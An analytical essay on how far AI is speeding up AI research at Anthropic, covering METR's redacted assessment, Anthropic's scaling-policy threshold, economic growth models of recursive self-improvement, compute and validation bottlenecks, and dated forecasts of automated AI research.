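METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, not of the research. If progress is twice as fast as before, the simplest reading is that AI accounts for 80 points of the 100% increase and other factors for 20. Without AI, progress would then be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI speeds it up by a factor of about 1.7 (from 1.2 to 2).

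On the same reading, the factor is only 1.3 using the estimate of 1.4 that includes all developers, and about 2.1 using 3, the upper figure that METR would not find surprising. All of these figures describe the overall pace of progress. The uplift to researchers' labour would have to be several times larger, because labour is only one of the inputs to progress.

Nobody outside the two organisations can check the 80% figure. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, confirms that the reasons for crediting AI are among the missing parts. According to METR, Anthropic made the redactions to protect confidential details that might speed up its competitors' work. This is plausible, since the evidence is about what makes research faster.

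Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the unpublished case is stronger than the public one. METR's wording supports a weaker conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence influenced it more than the published evidence did, but that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain about it. Full publication would let critics test nostalgebraist's explanation properly, but it might not settle the dispute.

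The assessment is still better evidence than the polls and counts of code. People from outside the company carried it out with access to measurements of the models, and they published a range that includes the possibility of only a modest acceleration. Some acceleration is likely, but its size and how much of it is due to AI depend on judgements that readers cannot check.

### Anthropic's risk reports

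The size of the speedup matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra's summary, progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The change must also plausibly be due to AI automating the work, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

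METR has twice reviewed what Anthropic's risk reports say on this subject in 2026, and its criticism changed as the models improved. In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It found the report's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated. In its updated review, METR notes how much the report relied on evidence that outsiders could not see, such as internal tests and monitoring.

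By August, the possibility METR had raised in its first review was the main issue. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the August report said that AI had made research at Anthropic significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that it gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

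In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. In a filing for its share sale that November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

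Both positions are compatible with the data. An index with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to distinguish a company at 1.9 from one at 2.1. The second condition is just as hard to apply. If the overall rate of progress has doubled but other factors caused a fifth of the increase, then AI is the main cause but has not doubled the rate by itself.

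## Whether the speed-up can feed on itself

METR's estimate of 1.9 suggests that progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as before. If so, better AI systems will arrive sooner and might speed up research again. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. They also need chips to test their ideas, and better software does not give a company more chips.

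In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems keep speeding up AI progress even if the number of researchers, the supply of computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. They argue that Good's intelligence explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

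### A model of software progress

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe technology in general. For AI, A is the level of software, and doubling it halves the training compute a developer needs for a given result. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

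In suitable units, the model is

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × R^λ

where R is research input. The number β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.6, doubling A cuts its growth rate by about a third if research input stays the same. The number λ is 1 if twice the input gives twice the progress, and less than 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. Research input combines labour, L, with the compute used for experiments, C:

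R = L^a × C^(1 − a)

where a sets how much labour matters compared with compute.

Now suppose that AI systems do the research. Better software lets the same chips run more of these systems, so L grows in proportion to A. If C stays fixed, then

growth rate of A ∝ A^(aλ − β)

and growth accelerates only if aλ exceeds β. The table shows how long each doubling of A takes with λ = 1 and β = 0.6, if the first takes 12 months.

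| Doubling of A | Labour is the only input (a = 1) | Labour and compute matter equally (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| 3rd | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 4th | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| 5th | 4.0 | 15.8 |

With a = 1, all the later doublings would happen within about four years of the start, no matter how many there were. Real software would reach some physical or mathematical limit before then, but progress could be extremely fast until it did. With a = 0.5, software keeps improving but more and more slowly, even though AI does all the research.

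### When extra labour runs out of experiments

The formula for R assumes that labour can always make up for a lack of compute. With a = 0.5, a hundred times as much labour gives ten times the research input, and there is no upper limit. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, a better formula might be

R = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

Both formulas give R = 1 when L and C are 1. If C stays at 1, multiplying labour by ten raises R to 3.2 under the old formula and 1.8 under the new one. Under the new formula, even unlimited labour could only double R, because researchers would be waiting for experiments. Growth would then slow as ideas got harder to find, no matter how good the AI researchers were.

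Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested which case is closer to reality by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies shift from labour to compute when labour becomes relatively more expensive. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can keep raising research input, but if it is below 1, fixed compute limits how far that input can rise, as in the second formula, where the elasticity is 0.5. Under that limit, growth could accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this "fairly implausible", since a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

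The study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The basic analysis gave an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes. Another analysis measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of a leading model. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. This analysis gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

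The same companies' spending therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need raw compute or near-full-size experiments. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio was constant, but a changing ratio could distort both results. The −0.10 figure is especially doubtful because a constant ratio implies that the number of near-full-size experiments a company had enough compute to run never changed.

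Much depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. AI researchers could use their extra labour to design experiments more carefully and test more ideas on small models. This would help a great deal if the results carried over to large models. If they often didn't, companies would still need expensive large-scale tests to find out which ideas work.

### Estimates of the returns to research

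Past growth gives a rough value for λ/β, the return to research. If software improves at a steady rate, growth in research input must be just offsetting the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Then

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

With compute fixed and AI doing the research, progress accelerates only if this ratio is greater than 1/a.

Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio at about 1, because software efficiency, the number of researchers and the supply of chips have each roughly tripled every year. At that ratio, any dependence on compute would make the speed-up fade. But they also list an estimate that software efficiency across the whole training process improves tenfold a year. That would give a ratio of about 2.1, just high enough for progress to accelerate even at a = 0.5.

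A 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought is more favourable to acceleration. It finds that improvements in AI software probably outpace the growth in research effort needed to produce them. In that case, the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. However, the report measures research effort by the number of human researchers. The computing power available for experiments was also growing, so some of the progress credited to those researchers may have come from additional chips. Eth and Davidson list fixed computing power as one of two major obstacles to such acceleration.

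The value of a is just as uncertain. In theory, a company that spends its research budget efficiently will spend a share a of it on labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. If a were one third, the return to research would have to exceed 3, which is higher than either figure above. But that estimate is for companies with human researchers, and AI labour may combine with compute differently.

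### How much each new model has to help

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much more productive each new model would have to make research for acceleration to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the effect of better AI on research effort, and the effect of better software on AI capability. The product must be greater than 1.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tenfold increase in training compute has typically added about 15 points. They assume a tenfold improvement in software adds the same amount. With a return to research of 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so adopting the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

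The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated in March 2026, the gain is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and labour is only part of research effort. If labour and compute matter equally, four times the labour doubles research effort, and the gain is about 4% per point.

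The 9% gain per point is less clearly below the 15% threshold than it looks. If software really improves tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% is also an average over a period that began when coding agents were of little use. If productivity rose to 1.5 times its old level over the first ten points, and then to four times the old level over the last six, the recent gain would be about 18% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

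In July, two of the economists involved, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discussed the work in a note published by METR (2026). They called the calculation "very loose" and meant it as a first draft. They considered shortages of data, compute for training and experiments, and compute for running the AI researchers, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these limits. They concluded that "we cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities", which is a much weaker claim than predicting one.

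### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled and inferring how much AI must be helping its researchers. The argument has three steps, each with its own assumptions:

1. **Software progress has more than doubled.** Capability depends on training compute and on compute multipliers, which are algorithmic advances that give the same result for a fraction of the compute. Cotra assumes that growth in training compute did not speed up, so software must account for the whole increase. If software had supplied half of earlier progress, it must now improve three times as fast. If it had supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
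2. **Labour has increased by the square of that.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally (a = 0.5) and that only labour has had a boost. Research input then grows with the square root of labour, so software progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast requires about 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.
3. **Ideas have become harder to find.** Several months of faster progress have used up some of the easier improvements. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more labour than reaching it did, perhaps 10 times the old amount.

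The tenfold figure refers to what Redwood Research calls serial labour, as if researchers had ten days of working time for each calendar day. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain but says it fits the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

The second step is the most sensitive to its assumptions. If a were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range would be about 3 to 5 times as much labour, and if a were one third, it would be 8 to 27 times. If labour and compute were such poor substitutes that R = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/C), no amount of extra labour alone could make software progress three times as fast. So if the speed of software progress has tripled without an unusual increase in experiment compute, that formula is wrong. That result would be useful evidence on the question that Whitfill and Wu could not settle. But Anthropic may have given its researchers more compute for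 experiments.

The third step depends on how long AI has been driving the faster pace. Suppose software used to triple every year and has improved 2.5 times as fast for four months. It is then about 1.7 times as good as it would have been at the old pace. With β = 0.6 and a = 0.5, this roughly doubles the labour needed, from about 6 times the old amount to 12. If the faster pace had lasted a full year, the labour needed would be about 45 times the old amount, far more than even Anthropic's staff report. Cotra's estimate therefore fits best if AI's large contribution is recent.

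Cotra warns that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. A tenfold uplift would not by itself show that the acceleration compounds. If the uplift had built up over the same 16 index points, and labour made up half of research input, research effort would have grown by an average of about 7% per point. That is below the 15% threshold, though it would be near or above the threshold if software improves tenfold a year. AI could therefore be speeding up research greatly without adding enough speed at each step to sustain the acceleration.

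### Chips, energy and slow validation

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI can bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data, creating a second feedback loop. This loop is slower because factories and power stations take years to build and depend on investors and local politics. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

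Anthropic considers similar limits in *When AI builds itself*. Progress could stall if chip production, the electricity grid or the connections between chips failed to keep up, or if more data and compute could not produce good research judgement. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has continued on the same curve so far. But test scores from 2026 would not reflect an electricity shortage that begins in 2028.

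Anthropic also argues that AI progress rarely depends on brilliant new ideas. It says that researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude is already good at this work. It concludes that progress would compound even if Claude never developed good research judgement. This is a reasonable argument that AI can supply a lot of labour, but it is incomplete because it does not address two factors in the growth model: how fast ideas get harder to find and how much research depends on compute.

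Some algorithms may help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that pre-training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If this difference is a basic property of algorithms, AI researchers with fixed compute would soon run out of ways to use better ideas. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing, and AI researchers with a fixed supply might look for different ones.

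An acceleration could also be real but temporary. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures, where tests take many.

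Slow tests limit speed in a similar way. If a project consists of 90 days of coding and analysis and a 10-day training run, making the coding and analysis ten times as fast shortens the project from 100 days to 19. Even if the coding and analysis took no time, the project would still take 10 days. Companies can partly get around this by running more projects at once, but that takes more chips, and a project that builds on an earlier one's result still has to wait for it. Human review can cause similar delays. Anthropic expects it to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

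METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica. This finding deserves more weight than general arguments about chips and power because METR had access to internal data. It does not rule out limits that would take more than a year to matter. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

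### What the "self" refers to

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects to the word "self" because people choose the task and the evaluator, and so decide what is worth measuring. Salvaggio compares a closed improvement loop to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes noise. Agents with the same training tend to settle on similar tasks, so they need an outside source of variety.

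As evidence, Salvaggio cites an experiment in which agents tackled research questions from human-written papers that were not yet published, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed at the research. They responded poorly to feedback and did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again.

The objection is a fair criticism of the name, because at present a whole company improves, including its staff, chips and money as well as its models. The feedback is still possible, since the growth model requires only that better AI adds to research input, whoever runs the process. The model's problem is its assumption that AI labour grows in proportion to A. If people still have to choose the questions and judge the results, their time is another fixed input, like experiment compute.

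How much this matters depends on how much of the work people still do. Anthropic describes a possible future in which setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude does the rest. If that share were 5%, and people did it no faster than before, research labour could become at most 20 times as productive. Automation could not raise productivity beyond that unless AI learned to do the last 5% too.

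### Dated forecasts

Forecasts of automated AI research differ partly because they concern different events. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to automate AI research from end to end, though not in 2026. He thinks a model could train its own successor within a year or two, at least as a demonstration with models less capable than the leading ones.

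| Date of forecast | Who made it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) in a METR survey, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | Effective compute will grow three times as fast by 2029: median chance 20% among experts, 8% among superforecasters |
| February 2026 | Thomas Kwa, in METR's notes | A simple model with eight parameters predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032 |
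| May 2026 | Jack Clark, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 60% chance of an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027 |
| November 2026 | Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Salvaggio | AI as good as the best human AI researchers within "a couple of months", and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier |

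The later forecasts are generally more aggressive, and recent events give some reason for that. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But METR's central estimate for Anthropic is about 2. The February and May forecasts came before METR's assessment.

Todd's dates come from extending a trend in Anthropic's internal data on automation. The trend may slow as it nears full automation if the last tasks, such as choosing research directions, are the hardest to automate. Patel's forecast for AI research will be the first that anyone can check.

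These dates don't settle whether the speed-up can sustain itself. Full automation would let research labour grow with the software, but if aλ is less than β, progress would still slow without more compute. Someone could therefore accept Todd's date for near-full automation but still expect only a burst of fast progress in 2028 rather than an intelligence explosion.
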